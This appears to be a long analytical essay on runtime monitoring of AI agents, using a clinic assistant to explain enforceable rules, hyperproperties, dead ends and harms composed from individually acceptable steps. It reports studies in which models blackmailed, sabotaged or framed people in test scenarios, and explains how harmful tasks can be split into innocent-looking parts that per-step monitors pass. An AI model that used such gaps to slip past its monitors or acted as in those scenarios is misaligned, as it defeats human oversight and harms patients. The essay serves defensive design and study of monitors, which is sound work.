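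In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a rigid rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model that had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. Anthropic says that thoroughly explaining its intentions makes training more likely to produce good values.

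Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the training answers also discussed the ethics and values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

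A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Claude had rewritten each answer in this set to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases. The results are good evidence that a model learns more from well-reasoned answers than from good behavior alone. But the experiments compared examples with and without reasons, and did not test reasons against a list of rules. A misbehavior rate of 3 percent would still be too high for a clinic that sends thousands of messages.

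Askell and colleagues still keep a few absolute prohibitions, and they think clear rules make most sense where mistakes are very harmful, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. The clinic's rules on consent and outside recipients fit this description well, because an attacker might convince a model that a patient has agreed.

A strict monitor can also conflict with a model's good judgment. A model that can reason about why privacy matters might rightly decide to call an ambulance for the patient on his way to the park. If the monitor still has only the original privacy rule, it will block the call.

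## Which rules can be enforced one step at a time?

Even if the clinic has translated its rules perfectly and every label is correct, the monitor can only judge a proposed step from that step and the ones before it, which is not enough information for some rules. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits long before language models could call tools, mostly by studying programs that guard files and networks.

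### Forbidding and requiring

"Never open a record without the patient's consent" is a safety property because it forbids something, and a violation can be seen at a specific step. "Report the danger", the duty the therapy assistant lacked, is a liveness property because it requires something to happen eventually.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, give compact definitions. A run σ is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and P(σ) means that the run satisfies the rule. P is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

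¬P(σ) ⇒ σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′

P is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it:

for every finite σ, there is a run τ that starts with σ such that P(τ)

If the assistant has taken 1,000 steps without reporting the danger, no monitor can establish that it has broken the rule, because it could still report the danger at step 1,001. The patient may be dead by then, so the clinic would want a deadline. A ten-minute deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because ten minutes without a report is a definite violation.

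Many ethical rules mix requirements with prohibitions. For example, "Tell the ambulance crew what they need, and tell nobody else" requires one message and forbids others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites a general theorem that every rule about single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can only stop the program. Such a monitor can enforce nothing but safety properties, for three reasons:

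1. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor does not know what comes next. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it gets to them. So the rule cannot accept any run that has an unacceptable beginning.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

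Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. "Report the danger" fails the second condition. When the patient has just written that he is going to hurt himself, the assistant has not yet reported it, so the run so far is unacceptable. The monitor would have to stop the assistant before it could report anything.

The clinic could try a substitute, modeled on Schneider's example of a seller who has taken a customer's money and whose only permitted action is then to deliver the service. Once the patient has written his message, the monitor would block every step except the report. But the assistant could still do nothing without breaking a rule.

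A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "report within ten minutes", because time passes even if it halts the assistant. Schneider points out that such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts steps instead of seconds. In the clinic, however, the monitor could prevent any violation of "report within ten steps" by halting the assistant after nine steps, and nobody would have called for help.

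Stop-only monitors combine well. If the clinic runs one monitor for consent and another for outside recipients, together they enforce both rules. But neither can override the other's block, so each needs its own exception for emergencies.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents that call tools. Before each call, a gate decides whether to allow it, block it or replace it with another, and the gate must not interfere with a run that complies. It can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track, and being able to replace calls does not add any. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether a text contains personal data, but in practice those answers often come from a classifier that makes mistakes.

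### Holding steps back and adding new ones

An edit automaton is a monitor that can also suppress a step or insert one of its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that these abilities let it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose the clinic requires that a note of the reasons eventually follow every change to a record. An edit automaton could enforce this as follows:

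1. The assistant proposes a change. The monitor holds it back but reports to the assistant that the change has gone through.
2. The monitor does the same with any further changes.
3. When the assistant writes the note, the monitor carries out the changes and files the note with them.

The record changes only if the note arrives. A monitor that can only stop the system would have to either allow the change without knowing whether a note will follow or block a change that would have complied.

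Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held back. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties. "The assistant must eventually close every record it opens" is not a renewal property, because the assistant might always open the next record before it closes the previous one. Every record would eventually be closed, but some record would always be open, so the monitor would wait forever.

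The method also depends on pretending to carry out actions, which works for a database but not for email. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the answer and then decide whether to send it. Ray similarly notes that an edit automaton can hold back a payment until a confirmation follows, but a gate cannot recover a payment it has let through. Agents usually need the real result of a call before choosing the next one, so a monitor can seldom hold calls back for long.

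Inserting steps is more promising for the duty to report. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or only observe them. In their scheme, a monitor can suppress an email but cannot insert one. The clinic could make insertion possible by giving the monitor a prepared message to the emergency services, with blanks for the patient's name and last known location. If the assistant had sent no report by the ninth minute, the monitor would send the prepared message. That would enforce the deadline, as long as some program had recognized the danger and the message got through.

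### Rules that compare patients

Two patients have the same symptoms and test results, but the assistant books one an appointment in two days and the other in six weeks. Either booking could be acceptable on its own, because patients differ in how long they can wait. The unfairness lies in the difference between the bookings, so a check that examines one patient's run at a time cannot detect it.

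Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of runs, namely those that the rule accepts. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, in which each set is the whole behavior of one acceptable system. If T contains every run that the clinic's assistant could produce, fairness between patients means:

for all t and t′ in T: similar(t, t′) ⇒ sameTreatment(t, t′)

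Some rules can be refuted by comparing two finite runs of a system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that such a rule can be reduced to an ordinary safety property by running two copies of the system side by side and treating each pair of runs as one. Fairness on average is harder to enforce because no finite run can refute a rule like "Patients from both districts must wait equally long on average". Later bookings could always even out the averages.

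A clinic has only one stream of real patients. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, therefore treat all past decisions as one long run. For any two people with details x and x′ who received decisions z and z′, they require:

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ distance(z, z′) ≤ δ

Once two similar people have received very different decisions, later events can't undo the violation, so a monitor can detect it. To do this, the monitor must store every past decision and search for similar cases whenever a new decision arrives. With models of more than 350 million parameters, this took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

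Some rules need less storage. The simplest example in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) is a rule that every run must give the same output, which a monitor can check by storing one run. If the output may depend on the input, the monitor has to store the output for each input it has received. A clinic that treats patients according to their diagnosis would need to store at least one case per diagnosis.

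Detecting unfairness is easier than correcting it. Suppose two similar patients need appointments, and the first is mistakenly given a six-week wait. A monitor that enforced consistency would refuse the second patient an early appointment, and both would wait too long. The monitor built by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues instead lists the conflicting earlier cases for a person to examine, which seems wiser.

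*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) shows that enforcing hyperproperties, which are rules about sets of runs, is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another without limit. It gives algorithms for narrower cases, including rules whose violations can always be detected from a finite set of runs.

Secrecy is often a hyperproperty as well. Suppose the clinic wants its replies to employers to reveal nothing about a patient's health. A monitor blocks the reply "yes, he has a long-term illness" and allows "no, he is healthy". An employer who gets no reply can then guess that the patient is ill. Schneider notes that a monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property that guarantees secrecy. The clinic's ban on outside recipients does this, because no employer gets a reply about any patient. It also blocks the reply that a healthy patient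 wanted his employer to get.

### A rule that needs one bit of memory

Most of the clinic's rules need far less memory than fairness does. Suppose the assistant sends files by name and the monitor cannot read their contents. To be on the safe side, the clinic forbids the assistant to send anything outside once it has opened a record in the same run. Schneider draws almost the same rule, for programs that read files and send messages, as an automaton with two states. The clinic's version looks like this:

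```
                      opens a record
 [NO RECORD OPENED] ------------------> [RECORD OPENED]

 any other step:                        sends outside: refuse
 allow and stay here                    any other step:

allow and stay here
```

The monitor has to remember only which state it is in, and one bit is enough for that. A memoryless check receives the proposed step and nothing else. Now compare two runs:

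- The assistant writes the clinic's opening hours to notes.txt and sends notes.txt to a supplier.
- The assistant opens a patient's record, writes a summary to notes.txt and sends notes.txt to a supplier.

Both runs end with the same call, so a memoryless check must either allow it in both or block it in both. Allowing it misses the leak, while blocking it also stops the assistant from sending out the opening hours. A better classifier or a longer list of rules would not help, because the runs differ only in their earlier steps.

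The two-state version is crude because once the assistant has opened any record, it can't send even the opening hours. A finer rule would need to track which files contain information from which record. Rules about amounts need counters. Ray gives the example of a daily limit on payments to each recipient, which requires a running total per recipient and day.

Memory makes rules harder to analyze. Ray proves that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever refuse anything. A program can determine this if the counters only go up and some further restrictions hold. A clinic that wants to test its rules for mistakes before using them has good reason to accept those limits.

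The automaton also works only if "sends outside" covers every way of sending. If the assistant can paste a summary into a calendar invitation and invite the supplier, the designers must have included calendar invitations in the definition.

### Dead ends

A monitor can apply its rules correctly at every step and still leave the agent with no good options, as happened when ghosts trapped Pac-Man in a corridor. In a dead end, the rules allow every available step, but each leads to an unavoidable violation.

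Suppose a clinic's blood test shows a dangerous result. The patient must hear about it by six o'clock, and the messaging tool releases results only with a doctor's approval. At five, the last doctor on duty asks the assistant to end her shift in the system, and it does, which no rule forbids. For the next hour, the monitor allows the assistant to sort files or wait, but nothing the assistant does can get the message out in time.

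Doing nothing is a safe default for rules that only restrict an agent's own actions. For example, an assistant can't leak information if it does nothing. Dead ends, where the agent can no longer avoid breaking a rule, arise because the environment changes even when the agent doesn't act. The ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving, for instance, and a six o'clock deadline still arrives.

Coenen and colleagues call the run so far "losing" if no strategy can keep the rule against everything the environment might do. The monitor has to intervene before the run becomes losing, which may be long before the violation itself. A shield computed in advance, like those of Alshiekh and colleagues, can find these points by working backwards:

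1. List the possible states, the agent's moves in each state, and every state that might follow each move.
2. Mark the states in which a violation has occurred.
3. Mark every state in which each available move might lead to a marked state.
4. Repeat the third stage until it marks nothing new.
5. During the run, allow only moves that cannot lead to a marked state.

At the clinic, this procedure first marks the state "six o'clock, patient not told". It then marks "half past five, no doctor on duty, patient not told", because every move from there leads to the first state. So at five the shield blocks the end of the doctor's shift, although no rule mentions shifts. This is the right decision, but the reason for it is somewhat less clear than with a simple check, where each blocked action can be traced directly to a rule.

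To do this, the shield needs a model of the environment that includes everything that could follow each move. The model does not need to describe the inside of the neural network. If it leaves out the possibility that a doctor goes home without ending her shift, the guarantee fails when that happens. A model can also allow too many possibilities. If it does not state that a doctor on duty answers within, say, 20 minutes, it allows for her never answering, and the shield marks the state at five o'clock as lost before the assistant has acted.

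Probabilities offer a way between these extremes. The model in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the probability of each outcome, so a program can compute the highest and lowest probability of satisfying a rule across all the ways the agent might act. A shield could then refuse any step after which the best remaining chance of reaching the patient falls below 99 percent. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that such thresholds can look arbitrary, and say that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components. It is less clear how a clinic would set a threshold for its duty to warn a patient.

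A model of the environment is much harder to build for a language-model agent than for Pac-Man. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that current runtime monitors for such agents give guarantees about only the next step or a short stretch. It adds that model checking can handle richer rules over time, but that tasks of realistic size have too many states to search. A clinic might do better by modeling only the duty roster, the clock and the list of urgent results. The shield could then prevent this dead end, but not one that depends on what a message says.

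### Duties that temporal logic cannot express

Designers often write the rules for a shield in linear temporal logic, in which □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". This logic handles "never" and "eventually" well. It has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after a breach. Take the clinic's rules that the assistant must not send a record to the wrong person, and that it must tell the patient if it does:

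□¬wrong ∧ □(wrong → ◇tell)

If the assistant never sends a record to the wrong person, the duty to tell the patient is satisfied automatically and adds nothing to the ban. If the assistant does make this mistake, it breaks the ban and the whole formula is false, whether it then tells the patient or conceals the mistake. The formula would accept the same runs if "tell" were replaced with "conceal". Dropping the ban does not help, because sending a record to the wrong person would then not count as a violation if the patient heard about it.

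One response is to extend the logic, as Makarova and Abbas do with an explicit operator for "the agent ought to see to it that", applied to statements about probabilities over time. The agent ought to bring about whatever results from acting to maximize expected value, so the verdict depends on how someone has valued the outcomes. They do not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, keep temporal logic but use it to describe violations instead of duties. They hold that no formula of the logic faithfully models an obligation. A formula can still state when someone has broken one, and each norm gets its own. With the end of the day as the deadline for telling the patient, the clinic's two norms become:

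V₁ = ◇wrong

V₂ = ◇(wrong ∧ (¬tell U endOfDay))

Each formula carries its own penalty. An assistant that makes the mistake and tells the patient the same day incurs only the penalty for V₁, while one that conceals it incurs both, so the honest assistant is now penalized less, as it should be. After each violation, the program resets the automaton for that norm so that a second misdirected record counts as a new violation.

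Their method applies penalties during training. If it rewarded compliance instead, an agent could collect rewards by dragging out its task, because it also complies with a norm that is not currently in force. Penalties discourage violations but don't rule them out, and someone has to set their size. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler prefer to let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one. They warn against ranking norms strictly when some risk of breaking the top one is unavoidable, because the agent may then neglect everything else to reduce that risk slightly. For example, an assistant trained to put confidentiality strictly first might never write to anyone, even an ambulance crew.

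A monitor could use the same formulas during a run. After a misdirected message, the violation of V₁ is final, but a violation of V₂ can still be avoided until the end of the day. If the assistant has not told the patient by then, a monitor that can insert steps could send a prepared notice.

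## How do acceptable steps add up to harm?

A composition failure occurs when steps that are each acceptable add up to harm. In the Pac-Man example, every move had passed the supervisor's check before the ghosts trapped Pac-Man in a corridor. In the clinic example, the assistant broke no rule when it ended the last doctor's shift an hour before a deadline.

To define the term exactly, let s₁ … sₙ be the steps of a run. Let cᵢ be the immediate context that the check uses to test step sᵢ, such as the arguments of the call and the current database entries. A composition failure occurs when

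pass(cᵢ, sᵢ) for every i from 1 to n, and harm(s₁ … sₙ)

where "harm" is true if the whole run breaks a rule or hurts somebody. This leaves out mistakes in the check itself, such as grounding errors. In a composition failure, every verdict is correct by the check's own rule.

Whether a harm counts as a composition failure also depends on how much context the check uses. The leak through notes.txt is a composition failure for a memoryless check, but not for a monitor that keeps track of the opened record.

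### Four routes to harm

Acceptable steps can add up to harm in at least four ways, all of which could happen in the clinic:

1. Information gathers until a routine message leaks it. The assistant spends a morning answering doctors' questions from patients' records, and the answers pile up in its session log. At noon the firm that maintains the software asks for an error report, and the assistant attaches the log. The check only stops attachments that come from the records system, so it lets this one through.
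2. One step creates the condition that makes a later step wrong. A doctor going on leave asks the assistant to forward her clinic mail to her private webmail, which no rule forbids. The next day the assistant sends a patient's summary to her clinic address, an approved recipient, and the summary leaves the clinic.
3. Harmless premises jointly entail a harmful conclusion. The assistant gives a researcher two totals, each covering about a dozen patients. By subtracting one from the other, the researcher learns one patient's diagnosis.
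4. Small harms pass a threshold only in sum. Each X-ray adds a dose of radiation that any doctor would accept. If the assistant books one whenever a specialist asks, a patient with many complaints may receive a total that no doctor would have approved.

Order matters in the first two cases. If the assistant had sent the summary before setting up the forwarding, the summary would have stayed in the clinic. The researcher, by contrast, learns the same thing whichever total comes first, so neither answer contributes more to the harm than the other. There may be no single X-ray that a doctor would call one too many.

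None of these examples involves bad intentions, but people can also cause such failures deliberately by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

### Answers that reveal a secret together

Database researchers have long studied how to stop people from combining harmless answers, a field called inference control. Suppose the clinic lets researchers ask for totals but not for facts about individuals. One researcher asks two questions:

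- How many patients take a certain HIV drug? 12.
- How many patients who take it live outside Mill Lane? 11.

So exactly one patient on the drug lives in Mill Lane. If the researcher knows that only one of the clinic's patients lives there, she learns that this person has HIV, although either total alone would have been harmless.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a proof with the same structure. It concerns the capabilities of AI agents, but it also fits the two totals. Let u₁ and u₂ be the totals and f the forbidden diagnosis. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that someone can obtain from it:

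cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but their union is not, so a designer who approves each part separately has no guarantee about the combination. Spera, who holds a provisional patent on a related checking method, acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew the underlying mathematics. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly conclude that a group of agents that run programs can behave unsafely even if each agent is provably safe alone.

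Spera also examined 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that the conditions for such failures are common, but it doesn't show how often harm follows.

In this model, adding something to an unsafe set can never make it safe again. This is realistic for secrets, because the researcher can't unlearn the diagnosis. It fits other ethical problems less well, because a later step can sometimes put things right. If the assistant schedules a drug that reacts badly with another the patient is due to take, it can prevent the harm by canceling one of them.

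*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on database access, points out that withholding only the sensitive facts can still leak them when the remaining data depend on the hidden data. For example, a clinic that hides a diagnosis but shows the patient's medicines can reveal the diagnosis. The paper therefore aims for "full deniability", a stricter standard under which the answers reveal nothing about the sensitive data.

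Another defense is an auditor, a program that compares each new question with the answers it has already given and refuses if the combination would reveal a secret. But a refusal can reveal the secret too. The lecture slides in the University of Texas at Austin's *Query Auditing* credit a well-known example of this to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Applied to three patients' changes in weight over a year, it goes like this:

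1. The researcher asks for the sum of the three changes. The auditor answers 15 kilos.
2. She asks for the largest of the three. The auditor refuses.
3. The largest change can't be below 5 kilos, because then the sum would be below 15.
4. If it were above 5, many combinations would still be possible, since patients can also lose weight. The auditor would have had no reason to refuse.
5. So the largest change is exactly 5 kilos, which means that all three patients gained 5 kilos.

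The auditor's refusal was supposed to protect the three figures, but it disclosed all of them. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) solves this by having the auditor decide whether to refuse without using the true answer to the new question. The auditor uses only the questions and its earlier answers, which the researcher also has. She could therefore predict the refusal herself, so she learns nothing new from it. But such an auditor has to refuse whenever any possible answer would be revealing, even if the true one is harmless. In the example, it would refuse to give the largest change regardless of what the patients weighed.

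A monitor that explains its refusals, as *NOMOS* does, can reveal even more, because the explanation may confirm that there is a diagnosis to hide.

### Permitted separately, forbidden together

Ordinary morality has the same structure. A father has promised his daughter that he will spend at least one day of the weekend with her. He may work on Saturday, and he may work on Sunday, but he may not do both. In the notation of deontic logic, his promise creates this obligation:

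O(¬saturday ∨ ¬sunday)

It does not follow that he must stay home on Saturday or that he must stay home on Sunday, so each day's work is weakly permitted. The obligation is equivalent to a ban on working both days:

P(saturday), P(sunday), but ¬P(saturday ∧ sunday)

Two acts can each be permitted without being permitted together, so in general P(p) and P(q) do not imply P(p ∧ q). A check that tests each day's work against the promise without knowing about the other day has to allow the work on both days.

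*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) argues that planning systems should judge whole plans, and that judging steps one by one can also be too strict. A vaccination hurts, so a rule against ever making a patient worse off would forbid it, even though the vaccine protects the patient later.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) agree in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* that single decisions may not make sense out of context. In their example, a care robot tries to get an elderly man to exercise. It can beg him, or it can falsely tell him that it will be decommissioned if he stays unhealthy. But their deontological rule rejects the second plan because lying is bad in itself, so checking each step on its own would catch it too.

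### When is a whole plan permissible?

Lindner and colleagues give every action and every fact about the world a moral score, u, which is negative if the action or fact is bad. They then define several ethical principles for plans. Under act-deontology, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself:

u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan

This is a step-level check applied to each action in turn. Their do-no-harm principle instead asks what the plan as a whole has caused. Suppose f is a bad fact that is true at the end of the plan. The plan is permissible only if

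f is still true at the end of every version of the plan that leaves out some of its actions

If leaving out some actions would have prevented the harm, the plan caused it.

The trolley problem illustrates the difference. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it to a track with one person on it. Lindner and colleagues score pulling a lever as neutral, so the plan passes act-deontology, but it fails do-no-harm because the one person would otherwise have lived. Doing nothing passes both principles, although five people die, because no action by the agent caused their deaths. Utilitarianism, which requires the best outcome the agent can reach, permits only pulling the lever.

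That plan has only one action, so it can't show how acceptable steps combine to cause harm. The forwarded mail is a better test. Setting up forwarding and sending a summary to a doctor's clinic address are both neutral, so the plan passes act-deontology. But the summary ends up outside the clinic, which is bad, and it would have stayed inside without the forwarding, so the plan fails do-no-harm.

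The principle has to cover leaving out several actions at once. Suppose the assistant emails a diagnosis to an employer and also uploads it to a website that the employer reads. If the assistant leaves out only one of these actions, the employer still learns the diagnosis, so preventing the harm requires leaving out both. Testing every combination of actions takes much more computation than checking each action once.

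*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler test, in which a plan causes a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and is an effect of some action in the plan. A planner can enforce this by keeping one marker for each kind of harm, without trying out shorter plans.

The two definitions agree on the trolley case but differ if the employer already knows the diagnosis and the assistant sends it again. The 2019 principle permits the message because the employer would have known anyway, while the 2022 test counts the message as causing the harm. Many people would side with the 2022 test, since a breach of confidence seems wrong even if the information is already known.

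The earlier definition handles the forwarded summary better. It lets an action have an effect only under certain conditions, and it includes events that the agent doesn't control, such as a mail server passing on a message. The 2022 version has neither feature. A leak is not among the effects of "sends the summary to the doctor", so the plan passes unless the designer foresees the combination and adds a separate action called "sends the summary to a forwarded address".

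Under both definitions, harm depends on the final state of the world. If the assistant sends a record to the wrong person and then gets that person to delete it, the harm may no longer count. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that stays true once it becomes true, such as "a stranger has read the record". Both definitions also apply to plans that are complete in advance, while a language-model agent often chooses its next call only after it gets the result of the last one.

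### The self-torturer

It was unclear which of the X-rays was one too many. Philosophers know this difficulty from Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it alone, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to turn it up. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

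The self-torturer in Quinn's puzzle prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Quinn advised that he choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more turn will still look like a good deal when he gets there.

Quinn's puzzle is about prudence, because the man hurts only himself. Derek Parfit described a moral version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

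Such cases have led to a dispute about whether permissibility belongs to single acts or to whole courses of action. On one view, permissibility belongs first to the whole course, and a step is permissible if it is part of some permissible course open to the person. By this standard, the father may work on Saturday because he can still keep his promise on Sunday.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter objected to this in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In their example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a certain book. The best course open to him is to accept the invitation and write the review, and by that standard he ought to accept. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting somebody else write one. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, because what matters is what he would actually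 do. Their critics reply that this excuses him from a duty because of his own laziness.

Standard deontic logic supports the critics. In that logic, O(accept ∧ write) implies O(accept), so if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter reject this inference.

The dispute matters for monitors. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to pass on a message, and the assistant is about to agree. A monitor that checks only whether a good continuation exists will allow this, because the assistant could pass the message on. But if the assistant often forgets, it would do better to tell the patient to call the doctor. Jackson and Pargetter's view seems safer for monitoring an unreliable agent.

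In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that a goal like living without much pain is vague, so no particular turn of the dial defeats it. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum concludes that someone can be rational at every moment and still be irrational over the whole period. If something similar holds in ethics, even a perfect check on single steps would pass every one of them, because only the series as a whole would be wrong.

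The clinic could follow Quinn's advice and set a limit in advance. Suppose the assistant may postpone a routine appointment by a few days when the schedule is full. Each delay is minor, but after ten the patient has waited too long. A limit of two postponements is somewhat arbitrary and will sometimes block a third that would have done no harm, but without a limit, a full schedule would justify every delay.

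### How often does this happen?

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to composition failure by testing 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks, each in an isolated copy of a realistic software project. The harms included deleted data, leaked passwords and weakened access controls. These are mostly operational safety harms, though some of the leaks would also violate people's privacy.

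Their measure, the compositional-harm rate, is the share of runs in which harm came from a sequence of "individually benign-looking actions". It leaves out runs in which the agent achieved nothing useful or refused without good reason. The rate ranged from 5.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, with an average of 21.0 percent across the models. It varied with the source of the danger:

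| Source of the danger | Runs with any harm | Runs with compositional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions hidden in the project | 70.1% | 23.0% |
| No attacker, but a risky shortcut is available | 68.3% | 15.0% |
| Warnings in the project that the agent should heed | 82.5% | 24.1% |

The rate also varied with the type of harm a task tested. It was 32.9 percent for unauthorized access, 28.1 percent for information leaks, and 8.1 percent for file deletion. This makes sense because a single command can delete a folder, while a leak usually requires the agent to read something and then send it.

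These figures don't show how often a step-level check would fail, because the steps had not passed one. Some of the benign-looking steps might have failed a well-written rule. A language model judged whether the harm was compositional, and its published prompt doesn't define the term. A program also flagged certain patterns, such as reading data and then sending it out. People reviewed 360 of the language model's decisions and agreed with 350, but they were checking the overall outcome of each run, not whether the harm was compositional. Every task contained a hazard by design, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. Still, harm without any single obviously dangerous command seems to be common in risky situations, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

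Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, come closer to the formal definition because they tested the parts separately. They studied the harness, the software around a model, which includes its memory, prompts, skills and tools. Some agents now update their own harnesses as they gain experience. In one example, a rule lets everyone in an authorized group use the stored bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. A check on Bob's later request would pass because he is authorized by then.

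For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent four times: with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three runs were safe, each update alone left the agent as useful as before, and the agent broke a safety rule with both. They also tested sets of three updates, for which every smaller combination had to be safe:

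| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe only together | Sets of three unsafe only together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

No attacker had written any of the updates. Developers would have missed the failures in sets of three even if they had tested every pair. The study used a single model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates differ so much between benchmarks that they are a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere. The study also combined software updates rather than steps in a run, so it supports the general point that acceptable parts can combine to cause harm more than it supports any particular figure for step-level checks.

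Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that keeps a list of combinations of updates that might interact. It runs a safety check on an action only when every update in a listed combination is in use. With the monitor, the number of unsafe pairs fell from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench, although it checked only 20 to 34 percent of the agent's actions. But it can catch only the combinations on its list, and it relies on a language model to judge which new ones are plausible enough to add.

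## Can a check that remembers the sequence catch the harm?

Memory clearly helps with some composition failures. *NEXUS* (2026) compares a rule-based monitor with and without a record of earlier steps on 120 multi-turn sessions. In one session, the agent comes across sensitive data in the first turn and makes an ordinary network request in the third. Only the monitor with memory flags the request, because it has the sensitive data on a list. Across the benchmark, the monitor caught every critical turn with memory and none without it. But the kinds of risk in these sessions closely match the patterns the memory tracks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch harm in other sequences.

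### SafetyDrift: how close is a violation?

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, wanted a monitor that intervenes several steps before a violation. Theirs reduces the trace to three facts:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. The scale runs from none through public, internal and sensitive data to credentials such as passwords.
- Capability is the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
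- Reversibility is whether the agent can undo its actions fully, partly or not at all.

The first two can rise but never fall. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. These rules concern data security and confidentiality, so they cover only a small part of ethics.

In the clinic, the levels would change like this:

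1. The assistant opens a patient's record. It has now accessed sensitive data but has only read it, so the level is mild.
2. It writes a summary to a file. The level is still mild.
3. It emails the summary. Sensitive data, network use and an action that nobody can undo add up to a violation.

To intervene before the email, the monitor needs to know how likely a violation is from "mild". Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated this from recorded runs by counting how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step:

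| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

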